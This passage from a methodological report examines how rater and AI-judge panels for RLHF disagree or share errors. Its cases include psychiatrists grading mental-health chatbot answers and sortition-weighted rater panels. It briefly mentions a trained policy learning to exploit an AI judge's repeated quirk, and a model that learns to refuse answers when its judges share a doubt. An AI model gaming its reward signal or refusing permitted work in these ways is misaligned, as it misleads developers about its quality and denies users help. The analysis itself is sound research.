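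One check suggests that this concern is real. When one of the models rescored some of the parties from cited documents instead of from memory, its scores moved by 3.7 points on average, compared with an average gap of only 1.9 to 2.3 points between any one model and the others. Human experts have not yet scored the parties, so nobody knows how often the models are wrong together.

Models can also split sharply on one question even when their overall agreement is high. When asked whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the movement that overthrew Syria's government, was for or against the regime, five models gave −9 or −10 and four gave between +7 and +8. Their answers drew on the same facts, but some interpreted "the regime" as the old government and others as the new one. Replacing one of the five with a model that used the other interpretation would move the median from −9 to about +7. Gara reports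 such cases as a range.

A standard formula converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose that each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the judges' scores are uncorrelated, the effective number of judges, n, equals the panel size, k. A positive correlation ρ caps n at 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a very large panel is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

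*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models choosing the better of two answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
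|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In both studies, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. Mixing strong and weak models did more to make judges independent, but a higher equivalent number does not guarantee a more accurate panel. The majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven, because the three models were more accurate individually.

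Shared errors also make unanimity less informative. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of answers. A shared blind spot misleads all three on 10% of answers, and on the rest each errs independently 11% of the time. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, so they are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. When they are unanimous, they are wrong 14% of the time, compared with 1.5% if all their errors were independent. Adding more judges with the same blind spot could not bring the majority's error rate below 10%. Kohli found the same pattern in real data. When the nine models were unanimous, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

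A rule that drops answers the judges disagree on cannot catch these mistakes, because the judges agree on them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, the trained model refuses to answer, and that using a jury of judges does not prevent this.

### What carries over to human experts

The formula also applies to people. Three clinicians who trained in the same tradition may share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three clinicians from different traditions. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which is better than the AI panel. But Kohli treats the people as interchangeable, so the estimate misses habits that persist from one question to the next. Kohli also assumes the human majority is correct, so the estimate cannot reveal a mistake that most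 people make.

The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to expert panels. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures imply that any two of their three models agreed on a little over 90% of verdicts on average, while two of the physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study would agree on only about 70% of pairs. The tasks differ, but replacing an expert may well change more labels than replacing one leading AI judge with another. But some of the experts' disagreement is inconsistency that averages out over many labels, whereas an AI judge can repeat the same quirk across thousands of answers, which makes the quirk easier for a policy to learn and exploit.

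Calculating the correlation between errors also requires knowing the correct answers, and a question such as whether a mental-health chatbot should use disclaimers may not have a correct answer. If three clinicians all favour disclaimers because their profession teaches them to, a developer who wants the model to follow that profession would want it to learn their shared view. For a developer who wants the model to follow the public, the same agreement could be a bias that hiring more clinicians would not remove.

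## Whether expert disagreement is principle or error

Two experts who prefer different answers may want different things from a chatbot, or one of them may have misread the instructions, lacked a fact or been tired. A developer can reduce mistakes by collecting more labels or writing a clearer rubric. If the experts hold different principles, collecting more labels only measures the dispute more precisely, and choosing the panel means taking a side. The most detailed case that experts disagree on principle comes from the three psychiatrists whose low ICCs were an earlier example.

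### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts in which an imaginary user describes a problem such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, heavy drinking or ADHD. The prompts varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them.

Three certified psychiatrists graded all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. Two safety factors covered how severe any harm could be and how likely it was. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries (whether the answer makes the chatbot's limits clear) and actionability (whether it suggests practical next steps). Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, grading practice answers and discussing their differences. They then graded alone, without knowing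 which model had written each answer. Afterwards, each gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

Agreement was poor on every factor. ICC(2,1) ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Across all factors, psychiatrist A's grades averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. (These are not the experts A, B and C of the disclaimer example.)

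Jafari and colleagues trace the differences to three clinical outlooks. Expert A put safety first and passed answers that avoided harm, even if they did little therapeutic good. Expert B asked whether an answer would lead someone to seek help, and failed answers that were safe but cold. Expert C stressed culture and context, and held that a chatbot that knows nothing about a user's circumstances must state its limits. The researchers conclude that the disagreement is principled, that more discussion would not remove it, and that averaging the grades produces a standard that none of the three experts holds.

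The dispute over boundaries is the best evidence that the experts disagreed on principle. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%). In the interview, C reported giving high grades only when the chatbot told the user that it was an AI and not a professional, which few answers did. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. C's rule explains nearly all of C's grades, and both positions are reasonable.

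### How much of it is level

C's run of 2s is mostly a level difference, which would cancel out in comparisons. The published averages show roughly how much disagreement would be left. Let W be the average variance of a rater's own grades. The consistency ICC, which ignores level differences, is then

ICC(C,1) = ICC(2,1) × (1 + V(rater) / W)

V(rater) is the variance of the three psychiatrists' averages. The paper does not report W, but W has a minimum because grades are whole numbers. A rater who averages 4.28, for example, must have given more than one grade. Using the minimum gives the highest value the consistency ICC could have.

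For boundaries, V(rater) is 0.82 and W is at least 0.32, so the consistency ICC is at most 0.087 × (1 + 0.82/0.32) = 0.31. Level differences probably make up well over half of the variance in these grades, and at most 72%.

| Factor | Gap between highest and lowest average | ICC(2,1) | Highest possible consistency ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Empathy | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
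| Likelihood of harm | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Severity of harm | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Relevance | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Actionability | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Active listening | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Differences in the psychiatrists' average grades could explain nearly all of the disagreement only on empathy. On the other seven factors, the psychiatrists also ranked the answers differently. Correctness is the clearest case, because the three averages were fairly close but the consistency ICC is still at most 0.30. If the grades were normally distributed, two raters with an ICC of 0.30 would agree on which of two answers was better about 60% of the time.

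Some of this disagreement may be because the answers were so alike, since most grades for correctness must have been close to 4. Each psychiatrist also graded each answer only once, so the study shows that they ranked the answers differently, but not whether each would give the same ranking a month later.

Comparisons would not remove C's view of disclaimers either. In 85% of random pairs from this set, C would give both answers a 2 and so express no preference between them. But if a developer collected comparisons between answers that differ only in whether they include a disclaimer, C would always choose the answer with the disclaimer, and A might choose it half the time. The pooled rate would be 75%. With a β of 0.1 and even starting odds, that rate becomes odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favour of disclaimers. When nearly all answers lack a feature, raters may differ only in the level of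 their grades, but they can differ in how they order the answers once the feature varies.

### Where the explanation fits less well

The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which means that the psychiatrists' grades tended, weakly, to rise and fall together. The gap between their average grades is enough to push alpha below zero, but Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist graded an answer high, the others graded it low. The researchers also point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers to which A gave a 4. Since C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, the figure would have been about 92% even if their grades were unrelated.

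The rubric may have caused part of the dispute. It describes a score of 2 on boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and it requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role for a 4. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't diagnose anyone fits neither description. C may have applied the disclaimer wording literally, and A may have given more weight to whether the answer overstepped.

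The harm grades are harder to reconcile with the account of C as the strictest rater. C gave the highest grades for severity (4.73) and likelihood (4.78), and the researchers take this to mean that C saw the most danger in the answers, even though a 5 in their rubric means no foreseeable harm. Unless C used the scale backwards, which would be a plain error, C thought the answers were less harmful and poorer in quality than the other two raters did. Those two judgments are compatible, but they don't match the paper's description of C.

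Some of the grades also look like habit. B's grades for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, even though a warm answer can easily fail to mention its limits. B may have formed one overall impression of each answer and graded both factors to match.

Jafari and colleagues report that answers about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category, although in their table hallucinations rank slightly higher. The grades differed from their average by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal ideation, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 of a point, and the two categories are near opposite ends of the list. Still, the six answers that caused the most disagreement were all about suicide or self-harm.

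The study's largest limitation is that it had only three psychiatrists. Each outlook belonged to one person, so the study cannot separate the effect of the outlook from the effects of that person's training, specialty and way of using a five-point scale. The researchers also linked outlook to grades only after seeing the grades, and it would have seemed just as natural if the psychiatrist who put safety first had been the strictest. Three people also cannot show how common each outlook is in the profession. The researchers call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat the study with more panels.

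They also recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before rating, which would allow a much better test of whether disagreement reflects principle or error. If psychiatrists who declared the same outlook agreed with one another more than with the rest, outlook would explain a pattern that individual habit could not.

### Labels that are not stable preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that checking whether raters have preferences should come before debating how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people will answer a political question on which they have no opinion, and may answer it quite differently a few months later. Other people form an opinion only when asked, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. A label can also come from someone who misunderstood the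 task.

The researchers looked for such labels in PRISM, the collection of rated conversations from which Kirk and colleagues drew their panels, and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so the researchers searched for people who had rated identical or very similar text more than once. They counted ratings that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent.

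Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated the same answer to the same prompt clearly differently, with scores 35 points apart on average. One participant greeted a chatbot with "Hello", got a polite offer of help, and rated the identical exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

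The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves. The paper's broader figures for PRISM don't establish this either, because they conflict. In the main text, 20% of similar pairs are inconsistent, while an appendix gives 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a far larger number of pairs. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' assumption that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting. Participants often rated an answer beside several others, so a polite greeting may have scored lower when the other answers were better.

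PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but the researchers found three pairs of prompts that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. 17% of people's ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a rewording of it. Wording therefore affects labels, though three pairs are too few to estimate by how much.

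### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency biases labels toward lower harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65. If this is right, careless labels would make a reward model more permissive instead of canceling out.

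The measure of inconsistency here does not come from repeated items, however. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings

A person who rates every privacy prompt about the same gets a low inconsistency score. But prompts on one theme can differ a great deal, so someone who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous gets a high score, while someone who condemns them all looks consistent. The link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore partly reflect lenient raters distinguishing more between prompts on the same theme.

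The main result is that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation, described in an appendix, closely resembles the use of a small panel. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

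The appendix does not connect these counts to the 18.6%. The numbers would fit if there were about 150 prompts and the researchers had added the two counts together. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of verdicts. The simulation also does not test how many verdicts change when a random half of the raters is removed. Some would, because prompts with ratings near 50 can go either way. The result is fair evidence that the choice of raters affects majority labels on contested prompts, but weaker evidence that unstable opinions are the reason.

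All these raters were members of the public. Experts may have firmer views about their own field, but when some of the experts in Lin and colleagues' study graded business proposals a second time, most of the grades changed by a point.

Repeating items also cannot detect every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who understands a criterion differently from everyone else, but always applies it the same way, will pass any consistency test. C would probably have given nearly every answer a 2 on boundaries the second time too.

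### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's judgment can also shift with their condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who spend long hours on distressing material may begin to favour answers that comfort and validate the user immediately and delay any redirection. These effects will tend to cancel if raters tire in different ways, but if the same conditions push them all in the same direction, adding labels will not remove the bias.

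If a fraction f of the judgments comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the pooled rate rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% in favor of the comforting answer. The learned reward difference then shifts by 0.12, and with a β of 0.1 the policy would give the comforting answer 77% of the time.

So far this is a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changed the preferences of raters who compare answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list signs that an audit could look for, such as choices that drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts. They would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if choices stayed stable after adjusting for changes in topic, model and rubric.

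A small expert panel would be easy to audit in this way, and its grades could be quite affected by changes in the raters' mood. Each of the three psychiatrists gave 2,880 grades, many of them on answers about suicide, self-harm or psychosis. If a panel does most of its grading in a few long evenings, a shared shift in mood would look like agreement.

### Where experts agree more

Experts disagree less on some tasks, and those tasks suggest some of the reasons for disagreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged short answers that language models had given to fill-in-the-gap questions from medical study cards. The physicians saw a reference answer, marked each response correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. They had no calibration session and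 did not discuss the answers. On the 200 questions that all ten judged, pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.61.

The same physicians agreed far less on whether a question was easy, medium or hard (alpha 0.21) than on correctness (alpha 0.60). The people, questions and working conditions were the same, so the lower agreement must come from what the researchers asked them to judge. The physicians had a reference answer for correctness but nothing similar for difficulty. Most of them were also neurologists, who may find a neurology question easier than other doctors would.

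Two physicians judged each of the remaining 3,600 questions, and a tenth physician voted when they had not settled every answer. The extra vote resolved 92% of the open cases. This is little evidence of whether the disputes had a right answer, because with two possible labels a third vote will always break a one-to-one tie. A developer that reports such a procedure as consensus may be hiding a two-to-one split.

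Psychiatrists judging a long, open-ended answer have no reference to compare it with, but even judgments of emotional support can be fairly consistent. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to rate 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. With little or no training for the task, the experts answered 21 questions taken from three published ways of assessing empathy and a fourth that the researchers developed. Their median weighted kappa was 0.58. This version of kappa is closely related to ICC(2,1), so the result can be roughly compared with the psychiatrists' agreement.

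| What the experts judged | Psychiatrists' ICC(2,1) | Closest questions in Kumar and colleagues' study, with median kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 0.27 | Gave practical advice: 0.77 |
| Listening | 0.30 | Encouraged the person to say more: 0.69; showed understanding by paraphrasing: 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | Would make the person feel validated: 0.65; validated the person's emotions: 0.39 |

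The experts agreed most about things anyone can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether a reply conveyed understanding, where one question had a median kappa of only 0.29. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly each question defined what to look for. This suggests that clearer criteria could have raised the psychiatrists' agreement too. However, the replies in these conversations came from many people and probably varied more in quality than the four chatbots' answers, and greater variation alone raises agreement figures.

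Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. For nine of the questions, the recipients, who had shared their problems, also rated how the reply made them feel or how supportive it was. On six of the nine, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were. The median kappa was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers and recipients both rated generously, which would make their gap from the experts a difference in level. But the experts may also have shared a professional idea of what feels supportive that the recipients did not hold.

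### Separating the causes

A developer can find out which causes are at work on its own panel by removing them one at a time:

1. **Repeat some items.** Each expert judges a set of pairs twice, a few weeks apart, with the two answers in the opposite order. Some repeats fall early in a session and some late, to show whether tiredness matters.
2. **Clarify the rubric.** The developer splits each broad criterion into questions about what the answer contains and a separate question about what it should contain. It also lets experts abstain.
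3. **Let the experts discuss.** They write down their reasons, talk through a sample of disputed pairs, and then judge new pairs alone.
4. **Look at what remains.** Each expert states a rule in advance, and the developer checks whether it predicts that expert's choices on answers nobody has seen.

The first step gives an estimate of how much disagreement is lasting. Let S be the share of pairs on which an expert makes the same choice twice, and B the share on which two experts agree. If the experts make random slips at the same rate, and d is the share of pairs on which their settled preferences differ, then

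B = S − d(2S − 1), so d = (S − B) / (2S − 1)

If experts agree with themselves 82% of the time and with each other 66% of the time, then d, the share of pairs on which two experts have settled differences, is 0.16 / 0.64, or 25%. The experts disagree on 34% of pairs, and about three-fifths of those disagreements come from settled differences. If they also agreed with each other 82% of the time, d would be zero and all their disagreements would come from slips.

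Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to estimate d. With 20 repeats, a self-agreement rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 200 repeats, the margin falls to about five points, and collecting that many is practical with only three experts.

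For the dispute over boundaries, the second step would replace the single grade with separate questions about whether the answer says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether it diagnoses or prescribes. A and C should be able to agree on all of these. They could then say separately whether a chatbot ought to include the disclaimer, and any disagreement about that would have little to do with the rubric.

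Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because they worry that experts who talk for long enough will start to conform and their labels will no longer be independent. This is a good reason to have the experts judge new pairs alone after the discussion. An expert who had overlooked a dangerous dose should keep catching that kind of mistake, whereas one who merely gave way to a senior colleague will probably return to their earlier view. It is a weaker reason to skip discussion, since the psychiatrists' calibration session covered eight factors in 90 minutes, about 11 minutes each, and may never have reached the question of whether advice to see a professional counts as a disclaimer.

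A disagreement that remains after all four steps could still result from a mistake. A clinician who learned an outdated guideline will apply it consistently, explain it clearly and defend it in discussion. When the dispute is about a fact, the developer has to check the evidence rather than rely on the experts' confidence.

### What each cause means for choosing a panel

If most of the disagreement is random error, the choice of qualified experts matters little. Suppose three experts share the same preferences and each errs at random on 10% of pairs. Their majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8%, and replacing one of them with someone equally careful will change almost nothing. The developer should pay for repeated judgments and drop anyone who often contradicts themselves. It should not drop people for disagreeing with the others, which would remove C, whose grades on boundaries followed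 a clear principle.

Treating error as principle also causes problems. A developer that keeps a separate reward function for each expert, as supporters of preserving disagreement recommend, would preserve each expert's mistakes along with their views. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about personalised models, which assume that each person has stable preferences to learn.

An unclear rubric can make the panel look more influential than it is. Replacing rater A with another rater like C would have changed the grades for boundaries a great deal, partly because A and C were answering different questions. The developer should rewrite the rubric and measure agreement again before hiring anyone else.

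If experts make errors because they lack knowledge, the panel needs a different mix of experts. Among the physicians, the typical abstention rate rose from 3% on the easiest questions to 14% on the hardest. A developer can use abstentions like these to send each question to someone who knows the subject, instead of asking the same three people about everything. If strain is the problem, shorter sessions and breaks from distressing material will help more than adding members who work the same hours.

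If the experts differ in principle, the developer has to decide which outlooks to include and how much weight to give each. Collecting more labels from the same people won't settle that. A developer that follows experts could recruit several from each outlook and publish the proportions, but it would first need a survey of the profession to learn what they are. A developer that follows the public would put the dispute over disclaimers to patients and other users, and ask the psychiatrists only how each policy is likely to affect people.

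## Whether a representative panel makes a more representative model

A developer that wants a panel to represent a larger group can choose members by lottery while ensuring that the panel as a whole matches the group on traits such as age and education. Organisers of citizens' assemblies already do this, and a 2026 experiment applied the method to the raters who train a language model. The resulting model was better at following principles that members of the American public had written, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the panel being representative.

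### Sortition and the LEXIMIN lottery

To fill a panel by sortition, organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and typically only 2 to 5% accept. Some groups, such as graduates, are more likely to accept, so the volunteers are not typical of the population. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and a computer program draws a panel from the volunteers that meets all of them.

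Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection, because people from groups with few volunteers have to be chosen more often. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that an earlier selection program almost never chose some people. In one lottery for 35 places, the 312 volunteers had an average chance of 11.2%, but the program gave at least one of them a chance of 0.32% or less.

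Their replacement, LEXIMIN, finds the lottery over panels meeting the quotas that gives the least likely volunteer the best chance of being selected. It breaks ties by the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on. In the same example, every volunteer had at least a 6.7% chance.

Suppose four raters volunteer for a panel of two, which must include one graduate and one non-graduate. P, Q and R are graduates and S is not, so S has to serve on every panel. LEXIMIN gives each of the others a one-in-three chance of selection.

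### Hard and soft panels

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) proposes two ways to use such a lottery in training, under the name Democratic Preference Optimization. With a hard panel, the developer draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. With a soft panel, the developer keeps everyone's comparisons and weights each rater by their chance of selection. Both methods average each rater's loss over that rater's own comparisons, so people who label more get no extra influence.

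The two methods have the same loss on average. Let Lᵢ be rater i's average loss for a given model, πᵢ the rater's chance of selection and k the size of the panel. Then

E[hard loss] = E[(1/k) × the sum of Lᵢ over the raters drawn]

= (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

= Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ = soft loss

The second line follows because rater i adds Lᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise. The third follows because every draw fills k places, so the probabilities add up to k. In the example with four raters, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which add up to 2. Both losses equal (L_P + L_Q + L_R)/6 + L_S/2.

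This equality holds for the loss of any given model, but training on different draws can produce very different models. Suppose P prefers answers with an AI disclaimer 90% of the time and the other three prefer them 30% of the time. The results below assume a β of 0.1 and an even start.

| Training panel | Chance of this draw | Preference for the disclaimer | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
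| Hard panel of P and S | 1/3 | 60% | 58 to 1 for |
| Hard panel of Q and S | 1/3 | 30% | 4,800 to 1 against |
| Hard panel of R and S | 1/3 | 30% | 4,800 to 1 against |
| Soft panel | – | 40% | 58 to 1 against |

The chatbot trained with the soft panel rarely uses disclaimers. All three hard panels meet the quotas, but one of them produces a chatbot that nearly always uses disclaimers.

### The experiment

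Sana and colleagues took their raters from PRISM, an international dataset of rated conversations. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, allowing each group's share to differ from its target by up to a tenth. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members.

They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full pool and on PRISM's representative US sample. Every copy trained for 3,538 steps, so training repeated the smaller datasets more often.

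The evaluation used the 75-clause constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI project as its standard. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a different random order each time. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes over the data | Average number of the other four models beaten |
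|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The hard panel's model beat the full pool's model in 61.8% of direct comparisons (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%), and the soft panel's model beat it in 52.0% (50.6% to 53.4%). The five models finished in the same order at all three sizes, and the soft panel's lead over the full pool grew with size. Sana and colleagues conclude that a demographically representative panel makes a model better reflect the public's values.

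### Other explanations for the result

The soft panel's lead over the full pool was only about a seventh of the hard panel's, even though the soft panel had the same expected loss and ten times as much data. If representativeness explained the hard panel's success, the soft panel should have done about as well.

The hard panel may have been a lucky draw. Sana and colleagues drew only one, so nobody knows how much the result would vary from panel to panel. The confidence intervals reflect variation in the test questions but not in the choice of panel. Repeating the experiment at three model sizes doesn't measure that variation either, since all three models learned from the same panel.

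The researchers suggest that the hard panel beat the US sample partly because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of traits from being left out. But the model learned only from the 145 people drawn, so giving everyone else a fair chance of selection could not affect its training.

Another possible explanation is that the hard panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times, while the full pool's model saw each one twice. Sana and colleagues noticed that training on smaller datasets had changed the models' parameters more. They retrained the hard panel's model for 2,200 steps and the US sample's for 2,100, so that the overall change matched that of the other models. The models still ranked in the same order, and the hard panel's lead over the full pool shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50 models beaten.

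This check makes it unlikely that the size of the update explains the ranking. But the hard panel's model still made about 12 passes over its data, and repeating a small dataset may affect a model differently from one or two passes over a large one. A better control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on data from 145 raters drawn at random without quotas. Sana and colleagues report no such control. With 20 panels of each kind, they could also have separated the effect of the quotas from chance differences in which raters were drawn.

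Unlike the full pool, the soft panel weights raters by their chance of selection and gives prolific raters no extra influence. The second change alone might explain the soft panel's small, two-point gain. A slight difference in answer length might also explain it, since the longer answer won 53.7% of all comparisons.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 raters belonged to PRISM's US group, and 27 were in the British group. The quotas did not cover country of residence, so a married Catholic woman of 40 could fill the same ones in Manila as in Ohio. Yet the model trained on this mostly foreign panel followed an American constitution better than the model trained on the US sample. Either nationality matters little for these clauses, or the test mostly measures something else, such as how clearly a model answers.

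Judging the model against the constitution makes that second possibility more likely. The constitution contains principles that both of the project's opinion groups tended to support, so it leaves out much of what divides Americans. A model can follow widely accepted principles without representing people on contested questions, where the choice of raters matters most. A stronger test would use contested questions and have members of different groups judge whether the model's answers reflect their views.

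### What demographic quotas miss

Even an ideal demographic panel represents people's opinions only to the extent that those opinions vary with demographics. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the two are related in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had a language model write a short description of the values behind some of a person's ratings. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from this description, from demographic details, or from neither.

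Demographic details substantially helped predict ratings only in a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was informative. In the other datasets large enough for reliable results, value descriptions predicted ratings better. Sorting people into two groups by their values preserved 60% of the useful information about how they judged chatbot conversations for toxicity. PRISM, another of the datasets, had too few ratings for a precise estimate.

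Other studies suggest the same. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that giving models raters' demographic details barely improved their predictions for raters who were not in the training data. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. But demographics do matter on some questions. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity and gender consistently contributed to polarised ratings of toxicity and hate speech.

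Quotas can correct a pool that has too many graduates, but they do little about differences among graduates. If demographic traits explain 5% of the variance in preferences, perfect quotas reduce sampling error only as much as enlarging a random panel from 145 to 153 people would. Separate quotas for women and for young people also don't guarantee the right number of young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out.

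The lottery can make this worse. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, used data from 86 real panel selections, removed the quotas for one trait at a time and checked how often the panels still met them. For many traits, the usual version of LEXIMIN had no chance of meeting the removed quotas, because it spreads its lottery over relatively few panels. Lotteries that spread the chances over as many panels as possible did better, even though they aimed to give each volunteer the same chance of selection as LEXIMIN did. This matters for rater panels because organisers seldom have a quota for a rater's outlook.

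LEXIMIN can also make a soft panel depend heavily on a few people, because it raises low chances of selection without regard for high ones (*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, 2024). In many of the lotteries that de Azevedo and Gölz studied, at least one volunteer was certain to serve. In Sana and colleagues' pool, where the average chance was 10.4%, that volunteer would have nearly ten times the average influence on a soft panel.

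### Why a few experts cannot fill many quotas

A small panel may be unable to match a population's proportions with a whole number of people from each group. Under Sana and colleagues' tolerance, a panel of three would need between 1.35 and 1.65 women to match a population that is half female, which is impossible. A panel of ten could include five women, but it could not match a group that makes up a quarter of the population, because that would take between 2.25 and 2.75 people.

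Looser quotas solve only part of this problem. Five traits with two values each have 32 possible combinations, and a panel of three can include at most three of them. If only a dozen qualified experts are available, perhaps one or two possible panels will meet the quotas, so the lottery will add almost no randomness. If only one candidate has a required trait, that expert will serve on every panel, and their habits will affect the reward model whichever panel is drawn.

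Whether an expert panel should match the population depends on its role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that representativeness matters most when raters have the authority to decide how a model behaves, like a "mini-legislature". If they instead supply evidence about facts, the developer should choose them for their knowledge. Three psychiatrists cannot represent the public, but they might represent the main views within psychiatry.

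### Balancing specialties and outlooks

A developer could balance an expert panel by specialty, school of thought or the patients its members treat. Each might matter for a mental-health chatbot. A psychiatrist and a psychotherapist may differ on when to recommend medication, and a clinician whose patients are often in crisis may want more warnings than one who mostly treats mild anxiety.

Specialty is the easiest of these to check, but the direct evidence that it affects ratings of chatbot answers is weak. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when judging cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

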